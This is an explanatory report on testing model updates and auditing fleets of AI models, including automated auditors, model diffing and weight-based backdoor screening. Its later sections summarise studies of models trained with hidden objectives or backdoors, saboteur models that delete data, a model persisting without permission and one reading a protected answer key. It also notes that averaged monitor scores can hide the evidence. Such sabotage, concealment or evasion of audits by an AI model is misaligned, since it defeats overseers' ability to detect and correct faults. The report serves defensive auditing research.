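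Pairing can also reduce grading work. When both versions give the same code, they are both right or both wrong, so the claim cannot affect the comparison. If the 2,000 claims had no known codes, a person would need to check only those where the versions gave different codes. In the table above that is at most 128 claims, or about four hours' work at two minutes each, instead of 67 hours for all of them. The drawback is that the insurer learns only whether the new extractor is better or worse than the old one, and would miss errors that both versions make.

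*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops this approach into a formal test for model updates. In the main set of trials, the test raised no false alarms in 2,406 comparisons where the new version was no worse. The paper also reports a power of about 92% on pairs of small language models with adapters. These models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so that result may not carry over to larger ones.

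Another way to save effort is to run only part of the test set and estimate the full score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* studied this on a changing agent and measured errors in the estimated scores and rankings, but not how often the shortcut would miss a regression or block a good update, which the insurer would need to know.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

If the new extractor fails on most of the first 50 claims, running 1,700 more is a waste. But the insurer can't check an ordinary significance test as results come in and stop when the result looks convincing, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate of a two-sided test from 5% to about 14%.

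Sequential tests account for repeated checking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It keeps a running total that rises with evidence that accuracy has fallen and drops with evidence that it hasn't. Suppose the insurer treats the old extractor's 95% accuracy as known and tests for a fall to 93%. Each wrong answer adds ln(0.07/0.05), or 0.336, and each right answer adds ln(0.93/0.95), or −0.021. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the extractor fails if the total reaches 2.77 and passes if it falls to −1.56.

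An extractor that made no errors would pass after 74 claims. One that was still 95% accurate would need about 400 claims on average, and one that had fallen to 93% would need about 510. The average is highest, at about 600, when accuracy is around 94%, because the evidence then favors neither result. A test with a fixed number of claims would need about 820.

A newer kind of sequential test resembles a series of bets. The insurer starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each claim that only one version gets right. A break multiplies the money by 1.5 and a fix multiplies it by 0.5. If the new version is no worse, breaks are no more likely than fixes, so the insurer can't expect to gain, and the chance that its money reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often it checks. Eight breaks in a row would take the money past 20 units and raise the alarm. For the fractures, the alarm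 would come at the 8th or the 11th of the 14 claims, depending on when the single fix occurred.

Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) recommends betting tests for models that charge per query, because the result stays valid even if the tester stops when the budget runs out. These tests are closely related to Wald's. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), betting with Wald's ratios gives his test without the lower limit at which a model passes.

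Sequential tests have practical drawbacks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point depends on the results, so a repeat of the same test may end at a different point. The tester also has to decide in advance how large a fall is acceptable. To reproduce the insurer's result, an auditor would therefore need the order of the claims and the stopping rule as well as the final score.

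### False alarms across a fleet

Suppose the insurer runs 20 tests on each of its 40 monthly updates, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. Even if no update made anything worse, the 800 tests would produce about 40 false alarms. If the tests were independent, 64% of harmless updates would set off at least one alarm, and a gate that required an update to pass all 20 tests would block about 26 of the 40. Staff who had to investigate that many blocked updates would be tempted to override the gate.

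Holm's correction, a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction, reduces false alarms. It sorts the 20 results by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as bad if the update had done no harm. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 to count as a regression, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a harmless update to 5%, so about two updates a month would raise one. But detecting a two-point fall at the strictest limit takes about 3,750 cases per version instead of 1,740.

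The insurer could instead repeat each failed test on new claims. Only about 2 of the 40 false alarms would recur by chance. However, each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point fall, so the chance that both rounds detect it is only 64%. Repeating the test saves work on good updates but lets more bad ones through, so the insurer might reserve it for categories where an error does little harm.

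### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool that combines several of these methods to test agents. Its verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. For example, suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its trials. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. The release gate deploys an update that passes, blocks one that fails and sends an inconclusive result to a person. It also requires a minimum level of coverage and applies Holm's correction.

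Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of agent, for online shopping, customer support and writing code. He reports that Wald's test needed 78% fewer trials than a fixed test of 100 trials, and that a method called behavioural fingerprinting detected 86% of changes where ordinary pass-or-fail tests detected none, but both results are weaker than they seem.

Bhardwaj says that a fixed test of about 100 trials can detect a ten-point fall in success rate with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. That is about right for a fall from 90% to 80% if the old rate is already known. If both rates must be estimated from tests, his formula gives 215 trials for each version. A team that ran 100 trials of each would miss such a fall much more often than it expected.

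The 78% saving comes from a comparison in which every trial succeeded, so the running total moved by the same amount each time and the test always stopped after 22 trials. The test needs more trials when an agent sometimes fails. In one of Bhardwaj's worked examples, an agent with a 90% success rate needs 52 trials on average instead of 109, a saving of about half. For an agent whose success rate has fallen to 80%, he gives an average of 34 trials, but his formula gives about 54.

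A behavioural fingerprint reduces each run to 14 numbers that describe, for example, the tools the agent used, its number of steps, the length of its answer and the cost. A statistical test then compares the averages for two sets of runs. The test could detect that the insurer's extractor had started to write much longer explanations, even if its codes were still correct.

But Bhardwaj did not introduce any regressions in this experiment, so the pass-or-fail tests correctly found none. The 86% shows that fingerprints are sensitive to changes in behaviour, but not that the changes mattered or how often the method would raise an alarm over two sets of runs from the same version. The paper also gives two figures for the same method, 86% in a table and 79% in the text. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

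He also claims that the full system can save 100% of the cost by analysing recordings of earlier runs. Recordings can show whether an old version broke a rule that nobody had checked at the time, but not how a new model behaves. By one of Bhardwaj's own theorems, comparing versions requires new runs of the new one. Old recordings can still supply the old version's half of the comparison if nothing else in the system has changed. The insurer's date error shows why that condition matters, since the coverage checker had passed its tests on stored output from the old document reader.

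### Contracts and release gates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes release gates for companies that rent language models from a provider. A company first writes measurable requirements for the model's behaviour, called "production contracts". It then groups its tests by risk and compares each group's results with a separate threshold. For a coding assistant, the paper suggests a pass rate above 95% for code that uses a database, correct formatting in every case and no security violations. If the new version misses a threshold, staff review it and may rewrite the prompt or switch to a fallback model.

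In one experiment, researchers manually ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Code for database queries and logins stayed stable. Outputs for tasks that required structured data changed more: one model wrapped its output in an extra layer of information, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A person could easily work around the extra layer, but it might stop the next component in a composite system from reading the data.

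The trial shows that a company can write such contracts and find differences with them, but it is too small to show how well the gates work. A model that failed one time in ten would pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. Some comparisons were between models of different sizes, not successive versions of one model. In another case, a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and Chishti and colleagues suspected that the provider had made an unannounced change. They had also seen identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance is an equally plausible explanation.

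They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. A 100% requirement is especially awkward for a model whose output varies. If the insurer's extractor formatted its codes correctly 99.9% of the time, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 format tests. As with the dates, checking every output with code would be more reliable than a gate.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a release gate by deliberately damaging a system that handles support tickets. Removing the system's main safety instructions cut the share of responses that followed policy by 97 percentage points on one set of 60 tickets and by 93 on another, and the gate blocked the release in both cases. It also blocked a subtler change that cut the share by only 8 and 2 points. A 2-point drop is about one ticket in 60, so a gate this sensitive would probably block many harmless updates.

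Release gates also work only if the company decides when an update takes effect. When a provider changes a rented model without notice, the new version is in use before the company can test it. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, therefore recommends continuous testing instead of a single check before release.

Continuous testing makes false alarms more likely because it adds more tests. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe a system at their company, Yellow.ai, that retested 35 customer-service agents every day for three weeks. Seven of the 735 daily runs found failures. Chaitanya and Gundakaram call these failures drift and say the system repaired them within a day by rewriting the agents' prompts. Each run contained 52 tests on average, so chance failures in about 1 test in 5,500 would have been enough to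 produce seven such runs. They don't report checking for chance failures. A chance failure would probably have disappeared on the next run without any repair, so rerunning the failed tests before changing the prompts would have helped to distinguish chance failures from drift.

### Measuring change without correct answers

Abbas and colleagues propose a drift statistic that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. It is the share of requests for which two successive versions of a system choose a different kind of outcome:

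D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here x is a request and g is the outcome, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. For the insurer, the outcomes could be paying a claim, refusing it or sending it to a claims handler. If the old and new configurations produced different outcomes for 60 of 2,000 claims, D would be 3%.

This could have revealed the date error before release. Suppose one invoice in ten had a date with slashes, and misreading it moved the treatment outside the policy period 15% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. Among 2,000 otherwise valid claims, about 30 would have changed from payment to refusal. Someone who looked at a few of them would probably have found the cause.

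Abbas and colleagues note that a change in outcome may be an improvement, so a high value of the statistic shows which claims to inspect and doesn't count as a failure in itself. They add that the statistic misses changes that leave the kind of outcome the same. If the new configuration paid a policyholder 400 euros instead of 4,000, both outcomes would count as payment.

It also needs a baseline for models whose answers vary between runs. The insurer could run the old configuration twice on the same claims and calculate D between the two runs. If D were 2.5%, a D of 3% for the update would be unremarkable. Abbas and colleagues offer a conceptual framework without experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well the statistic works in practice.

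### When several components change at once

If testing the extractor takes two days, the insurer will replace two or three other models in the meantime. The insurer can test every update in turn only if each test takes less than about 18 hours.

The insurer could instead release a week's updates together, about nine of them, and then compare last week's configuration with the new one on the same claims. This replaces nine comparisons with one, but if the new configuration fails, the insurer won't know which update is responsible. Engineers often find out by splitting the batch in half, testing each half, and repeating this with the half that fails. That would find a single faulty update among nine in at most four rounds. The method can fail when two updates cause a problem only in combination, because they may end up in different halves and both halves would pass.

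To find such a combination, the insurer has to test the updates separately and together. Suppose it has a new document reader and a new coverage checker, and the share of claims it handles correctly is as follows:

| | Old checker | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| Old reader | 95% | 96% |
| New reader | 96% | 90% |

Each update gains one point on its own. If their effects added up, the two together would reach 97%, so the interaction lowers the result by seven points. An interaction this large is easy to detect. Detecting a two-point interaction would take about four times as many runs as detecting a two-point difference in an ordinary unpaired comparison, because the estimate combines four uncertain figures instead of two and each figure has to be more precise.

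Testing every combination soon requires many runs. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varied three kinds of instruction in code-writing prompts and tested all 27 combinations on 164 problems with five models, which took 22,140 evaluations. Nine updates, each either installed or not, have 512 combinations. A covering array can include every pairing of old and new versions in six configurations, but it might miss a failure that occurs only when three particular versions are combined.

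Simultaneous changes also make it harder to undo an update. Suppose the insurer releases the new extractor on Monday. On Wednesday it releases a new coverage checker trained on that extractor's codes, and on Friday staff find a fault in the extractor. Restoring only the old extractor would pair it with a checker that has never been used with its codes. To return to a combination it has tested, the insurer has to restore the old checker too and lose any improvement the new one brought.

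## Experiments with methods for auditing many models at once

Release tests compare a new version with the old one, so they can miss a fault that both versions share. An auditor has to examine the model itself more closely to find such a fault, and few could do that for 40 models every month. Suppose the insurer's auditor has time for eight.

### Choosing which models to examine

If one of the 40 models is faulty and the auditor picks eight at random, the auditor misses it 80% of the time. If four are faulty, the auditor misses them all only when all four fall among the 32 unexamined models. The chance of that is

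(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) ≈ 0.39

An auditor would need to examine 21 randomly chosen models to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the four faulty models, or 38 if only one were faulty. Eight clean results are also weak evidence about the other 32 models. Even if 11 of the 40 were faulty, a random eight would include none of them about 6% of the time.

These figures assume that an examination always finds the fault. If it finds a fault only half the time, the chance of missing all four rises from 39% to 65%. Examining the models in turn doesn't help much. At eight models a month, the auditor would need five months to reach all 40, and by then the insurer would have replaced each of them about five times.

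The auditor can improve the chance of finding a fault by ranking the models by risk. Suppose ten models form a high-risk group because they decide payments, changed recently or attracted complaints, and the auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that a single fault lies in this group. By examining eight of the ten, the auditor then has a 48% chance of finding the fault instead of 20%. If the fault is actually equally likely to be in any model, the chance is still 20%.

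The drawback is that nobody ever examines the other 30 models, so nobody learns whether they deserve their low ranking. Auditing six models from the high-risk group and two chosen at random from the rest finds the fault 39% of the time, and the random choices gradually test the ranking. No published experiment seems to measure how well such rankings predict faults in a fleet of AI models, so the 60% is a guess. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that audits should continuously estimate the risk that a system violates stated constraints. Those estimates could be used to rank models, but the researchers argue for the approach without testing it.

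Random sampling is worst at finding interaction failures. A random sample of eight models includes both members of a particular pair, such as the document reader and the coverage checker, only 3.6% of the time. An auditor who instead picks the five models on one common route covers all ten pairs among them and can run the five models together.

### Using lineage

Suppose the insurer's 40 specialists are adapters on four base models, with ten on each. If one base model has a fault that shows up in all ten of its specialists, a random sample of eight specialists misses all ten about 8% of the time. Examining one specialist from each base model always includes an affected one and takes only four examinations, so the auditor can use the other four on the riskiest models. Grouping specialists by base model doesn't help find a fault in a single adapter.

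If specialists share a base model, a fault in one is a good reason to check the others for it. This takes few tests because the auditor knows what to look for. If a specialist misreads half of the invoices from a certain hospital, testing it on five invoices from that hospital has a 97% chance of exposing the problem. The auditor can also run those invoices through the base model without any adapter, which may show where the fault came from.

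A clean result is much harder to carry over to other models. If the auditor examines three of ten specialists on one base and finds nothing, five of the other seven could still be faulty, since a random three would miss all five about 8% of the time. Fine-tuning can also add new faults, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from a single base, Llama 3.3 70B, by adding adapters that gave each model one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An audit of the base model alone would have missed these behaviours in all 56 models, because the adapters introduced them.

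The auditor can safely carry over facts that an adapter cannot change, such as the data the developer used to train the base model. For anything else, each specialist needs at least a quick check of its own.

### Automated auditors

Language models can do much of this checking. One tool for this is *Petri*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An auditor model starts from a short instruction and holds a conversation of several turns with the target model, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target calls. Petri then scores and summarises the target's behaviour. An instruction might be to find out whether the insurer's letter writer misleads customers about their right to appeal.

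The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first trial covered 14 leading models and found problems such as deception. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes that make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that the company passed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026.

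Dish, an add-on released at the same time, runs the tests with the model's real standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. Anthropic introduced it to make tests more realistic, but it should also suit specialist models. A general model often becomes a specialist through its instructions, so testing the letter writer without its instructions would mean testing a different component.

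Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Three of the four human teams succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the exercise with an AI investigator, which succeeded 13% of the time because it tended to stick to its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be unrepresentative, because the developers had used the same exercise to improve the investigator. The investigator also relied on a search of the training data and on tools for reading the model's internal activity. A company that rents its models would normally have neither.

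A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. A third agent held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a published rate can come from very few scenarios. The developer used a version of Petri with 16 scenarios to test whether its models would weaken controls over themselves when a task gave them the chance. A reported rate of 0.3 for models making themselves persist without permission came entirely from one scenario. Another rate, 0.1 for tampering with an evaluation, came from a model reading a protected answer key after it had already worked out its answers. It didn't then change its answers.

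*ANCHOR* (2026) tests agents against malicious users and argues that existing auditor models often refuse to play that role or play it badly, which makes the agents they test look safer than they are. For the insurer, this would matter most in tests of the fraud scorer.

### What automated auditors find and miss

*AuditBench* has the most detailed figures. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess to it. In each run, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each model had 16 runs with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

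| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator worse. With the Petri summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions of its own and often pursued problems mentioned in them, such as self-preservation. It recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without. The summaries helped with some other behaviours, such as giving in to mistaken users, which the investigator recognised in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without.

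How the models were trained mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and were trained more strongly not to confess. An auditor who doesn't know how a supplier trained a specialist therefore can't tell which rate to expect. Repeating a run may help less than the averages suggest, because the investigator found some behaviours nearly every time and others hardly ever.

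Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so these results don't show how often the investigator would flag a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included sound models in a smaller experiment at Anthropic. They used an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four models fine-tuned from it. Three of the four had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

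The researcher classified all five correctly, but Petri's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the scores of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of them. For example, if five of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.02, an increase too small to notice. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

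The similarity between the models made the problem worse. Even the two sound models behaved erratically more often than the public version of Sonnet 4.5, so the saboteurs' average scores didn't stand out from theirs. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the public version. An auditor of many specialists should therefore compare them with a reference model from outside the group as well as with one another.

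Five models are too few to establish error rates. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. Even with no false alarms on the two sound models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

An automated auditor's usefulness for a fleet depends largely on its false-alarm rate. Suppose one of the insurer's 40 models is faulty, and its auditor runs a quick automated audit on all of them, then examines up to eight of those flagged. Suppose also that the quick audit flags a faulty model 60% of the time, close to the best result in *AuditBench*. If it flags 15% of sound models, the auditor misses the faulty one about 40% of the time, compared with 80% when examining eight models at random. If it flags 50% of sound models, about 20 models are flagged but only eight can be examined, so the auditor misses the faulty one about 77% of the time, almost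 as often as with random selection.

None of these experiments tested models while they worked together. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test across many systems in *CatchBench*, which scored 72 auditing methods, from simple rule checkers to language models, on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The methods had to spot failures from the configuration alone, from a run still in progress, or from a finished run. For the broken wrist claim, a list of component versions would probably not have been enough to spot the failure, but the record of the finished run would have shown an invoice dated 04/03/2026 next to a treatment date of 3 April. Zhao and colleagues warn that the way a benchmark gets its labels can let methods score well without detecting failures. For example, if all the failed runs happened to be long, a method could succeed by measuring length.

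### Comparing a specialist with its base model

An auditor can also look for what fine-tuning changed, which researchers call model diffing. It suits a fleet because it needs one comparison per specialist, or 40 for the insurer, and the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance what might be wrong.

The simplest way to compare two models is to give both the same requests and have a third model describe how their answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved version of this method performed about as well as one that reads the models' internal activity, and that it usually described the differences in more general terms. An outside auditor who can see only the models' answers could also use this method.

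*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a specialist model and its base model give to every possible next token (a piece of text). A word's score can rise without the model ever writing that word, so the scores can reveal a change before any answer does. The method runs both models on ordinary text and ranks tokens by how often they are among those the specialist scores furthest above the base. If the letter writer had learned to discourage appeals, words like "final" might score higher even on a text about cooking. The paper reports that this method was better than an earlier one at finding hidden objectives, including in harder cases where the earlier one failed.

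Other methods compare activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. One method averages the difference between the base model's and the specialist's activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text, then gives the result to a language model to interpret. A difference may come from the specialist's new weights or from the new kind of text it handles, and the two causes can be hard to distinguish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method in which researchers first train a tool that breaks the base model's activations into recognisable features. They then retrain the tool in stages, changing only the model or only the text at each stage, to see which change makes a new feature appear.

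It isn't yet possible to say which of these methods is best, because researchers haven't tested them all on the same measure. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers tested one by how often it flagged inputs that set off a hidden behaviour, at a fixed false-alarm rate, and another by how highly a language model rated a written description of the fine-tuning.

Tools that read a model's internals don't always improve results either. In *AuditBench*, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the groups trained more strongly against confessing. These tools examined each specialist without comparing it with its base, so the result isn't direct evidence against model diffing.

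Comparing a specialist with its base model can't reveal a fault that the specialist inherited, because both models have it, so each base model needs its own audit. The comparison will also reveal many harmless differences, since the insurer trained the letter writer to write differently from its base. When a supplier moves a specialist to a different kind of base model, the two versions may have no matching internal parts to compare. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a way to compare the internals of such models by training one tool on both.

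### Screening adapters from their weights

Running even a quick comparison on thousands of adapters takes a lot of computing, and a test may never include the phrase that sets off a backdoor, or hidden behaviour. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, avoided both problems by never running the model. LoRA is the most common kind of adapter. For each adapter, they calculated 20 numbers that describe the pattern of changes to the base model's weights. They trained a simple classifier on adapters with and without backdoors, and it classified every unseen test adapter correctly in three model families.

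*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) applies a similar idea to adapters that make an image model produce sexual images of children. Moderators can screen the adapter files without generating or handling any such images. The paper recommends using this method alongside other checks.

Weight screening takes the least compute of any way to check every adapter in a fleet, but it has worked best on faults that researchers planted in a known way. The insurer's new document reader had no backdoor, and its weights alone would not have shown that another team's model read dates month first. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that a different weight-based detector passed adapters that were harmful only when combined.

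### Graders that make the same mistakes

Most of these methods use a language model to decide whether an answer is acceptable. An auditor who doesn't trust one grader might use several from different companies and take a majority vote. If their errors are independent, three graders that are each wrong 10% of the time would produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. He then measured how strongly the models' errors went together and calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

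n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel had nine graders (k = 9), and the average correlation between pairs of graders' errors was 0.391 (φ), where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The panel was therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On the 319 pairs where they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though an auditor would need known answers to find out which model was best.

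Choosing graders from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. Many of the questions were ambiguous, which could make any group of graders look alike, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli studied only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so graders of letters might behave differently.

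Two later studies found much the same. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on labelling products for online shops, and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 separate votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 graders on Kohli's three sets of questions and got between 1.97 and 2.23. But in *SynthAVE* the panel did beat each individual grader, errors were clearly more alike within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), and adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. A panel can therefore be useful, provided that nine votes in favour aren't treated as nine separate opinions. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 questions, so the insurer could measure its own graders on a few hundred letters that people had already marked.

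Graders also tend to favour models like themselves. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families choose between two answers in 9,312 judgments. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared how different graders judged answers from the same family. All four families favoured their own, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The order of the answers had a larger effect. When the researchers swapped the two answers, graders changed their choice in 55.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

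### Measuring an auditor's independence

Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written separately to the same specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) recount in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the versions failed together far more often than independent errors would explain. Theorists later attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone.

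Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a protocol that grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | How far the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model, prompts and tools | It is the system's own account |
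| 1 | Another team in the organisation | Some tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The system cannot alter it, but its operator can |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation pays | At most the cloud service | Nobody can alter it unnoticed after it has been recorded |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component | The provider cannot fabricate it in the first place |

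If the insurer's internal audit team used ordinary logs and graded letters with the same model that wrote them, the audit itself would get grades of 1, 0 and 1, and an overall score of 0. If a supplier won't disclose a model's lineage, the second grade can't exceed 1. An auditor who doesn't know the lineage of the models should therefore assume it is shared when judging independence, but separate when deciding whether one specialist's clean result applies to another.

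The protocol also requires each record to state what it covers and a named person to sign the verdict. It has not been tested on a real fleet. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what it implies for a hypothetical purchasing agent with four kinds of fault. An internal team using a second agent from the same model family would catch and report 5.9% of two kinds of fault that the first agent had missed, and none of the other two kinds. An outside firm using the same model family and tamper-evident records would catch at least 8.9% of each kind. An internal team using different models and the strongest records would catch at least 51.6%.

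These percentages depend on assumed values. One assumption is that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the audited agent's. Changing two of the assumptions can move the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%. The figures also leave out anything the human team would find without its agent. Unless the assumptions are roughly right, the figures don't support buying a different model before hiring a different firm.

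The reasoning about shared errors rests on a simpler formula. If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ (rho), then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults (p = 10%) and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.44, the value at which nine graders count as only two independent votes, both miss about 5%. The formula for two reviewers can't show how much a larger panel would help. Ghanem and Al-Bander give two models of shared error that fit these values of p and ρ. All nine reviewers on a panel miss 4.6% of faults in one model and 0.9% in the other. Data on three or more reviewers at once is needed to tell which model is right.

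A check written in ordinary code avoids shared training, so the protocol places it at the top of the scale for shared components. But it can still repeat a mistake in the specification. If the insurer checked the document reader's dates with a program that accepted any notation, the program would pass 04/03/2026, just as the reader's own grader did.

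## Deployed services that changed: measurements and incident reports

Most of the experiments described so far used faults that researchers planted or updates that they chose. Evidence about changes to services in daily use comes from systematic measurements and incident reports. In a systematic measurement, researchers put the same questions to a service at different times, or to several providers of one model, and count the differences. They can learn how large or how common a change is, but as outsiders they can seldom find its cause. In an incident report, a company explains a fault in its own service, using internal records to trace the cause. These reports are little help in estimating how often such faults occur, because nobody counts the ones that go unreported.

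### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known measurement, now mainly of historical interest, is from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. For one task, the models had to solve 50 easy programming problems and return only code. The researchers sent each answer straight to an online judge, which ran it against tests. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% to 10%.

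Much of this fall came from formatting. The June version put formatting marks around its code for display in a chat window, and these aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected the answers. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, while the March version stayed at 52%. The update may have improved GPT-4's programming, though the gain is only nine problems out of 50.

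*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, argued that many readers had confused a model's capability, which is what it can do, with its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability much the same. The essay accepted that this is little comfort to a company whose product has stopped working. The new version wrote code at least as good as before, but a program that ran its answers directly would have failed nine times in ten. In a composite system, the extra marks would cause an interface failure much like the insurer's date error.

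The same update could also improve a system. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and expected every reply in a set format. The March version often broke the format, and the agent's final answers matched the correct ones only 1.2% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the June version. But when the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter.

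The study's arithmetic task shows how the choice of test cases can distort a result. In the first version of the study, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. The essay reports another test, on 500 numbers that were not prime. GPT-4's March version nearly always answered "prime" and its June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the original test mostly measured which way each version guessed. An insurer that tested a new coverage checker only on valid claims could make the same mistake, because a checker that approved every claim would score perfectly.

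Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with the essay's finding because the two tests used different kinds of composite numbers. The essay's had no factors below 30, which makes them hard to recognise as composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of all composite numbers are even. The March version of GPT-4 could apparently recognise the easy ones.

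The researchers also ran each version twice to check how much of the change could be due to chance. On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

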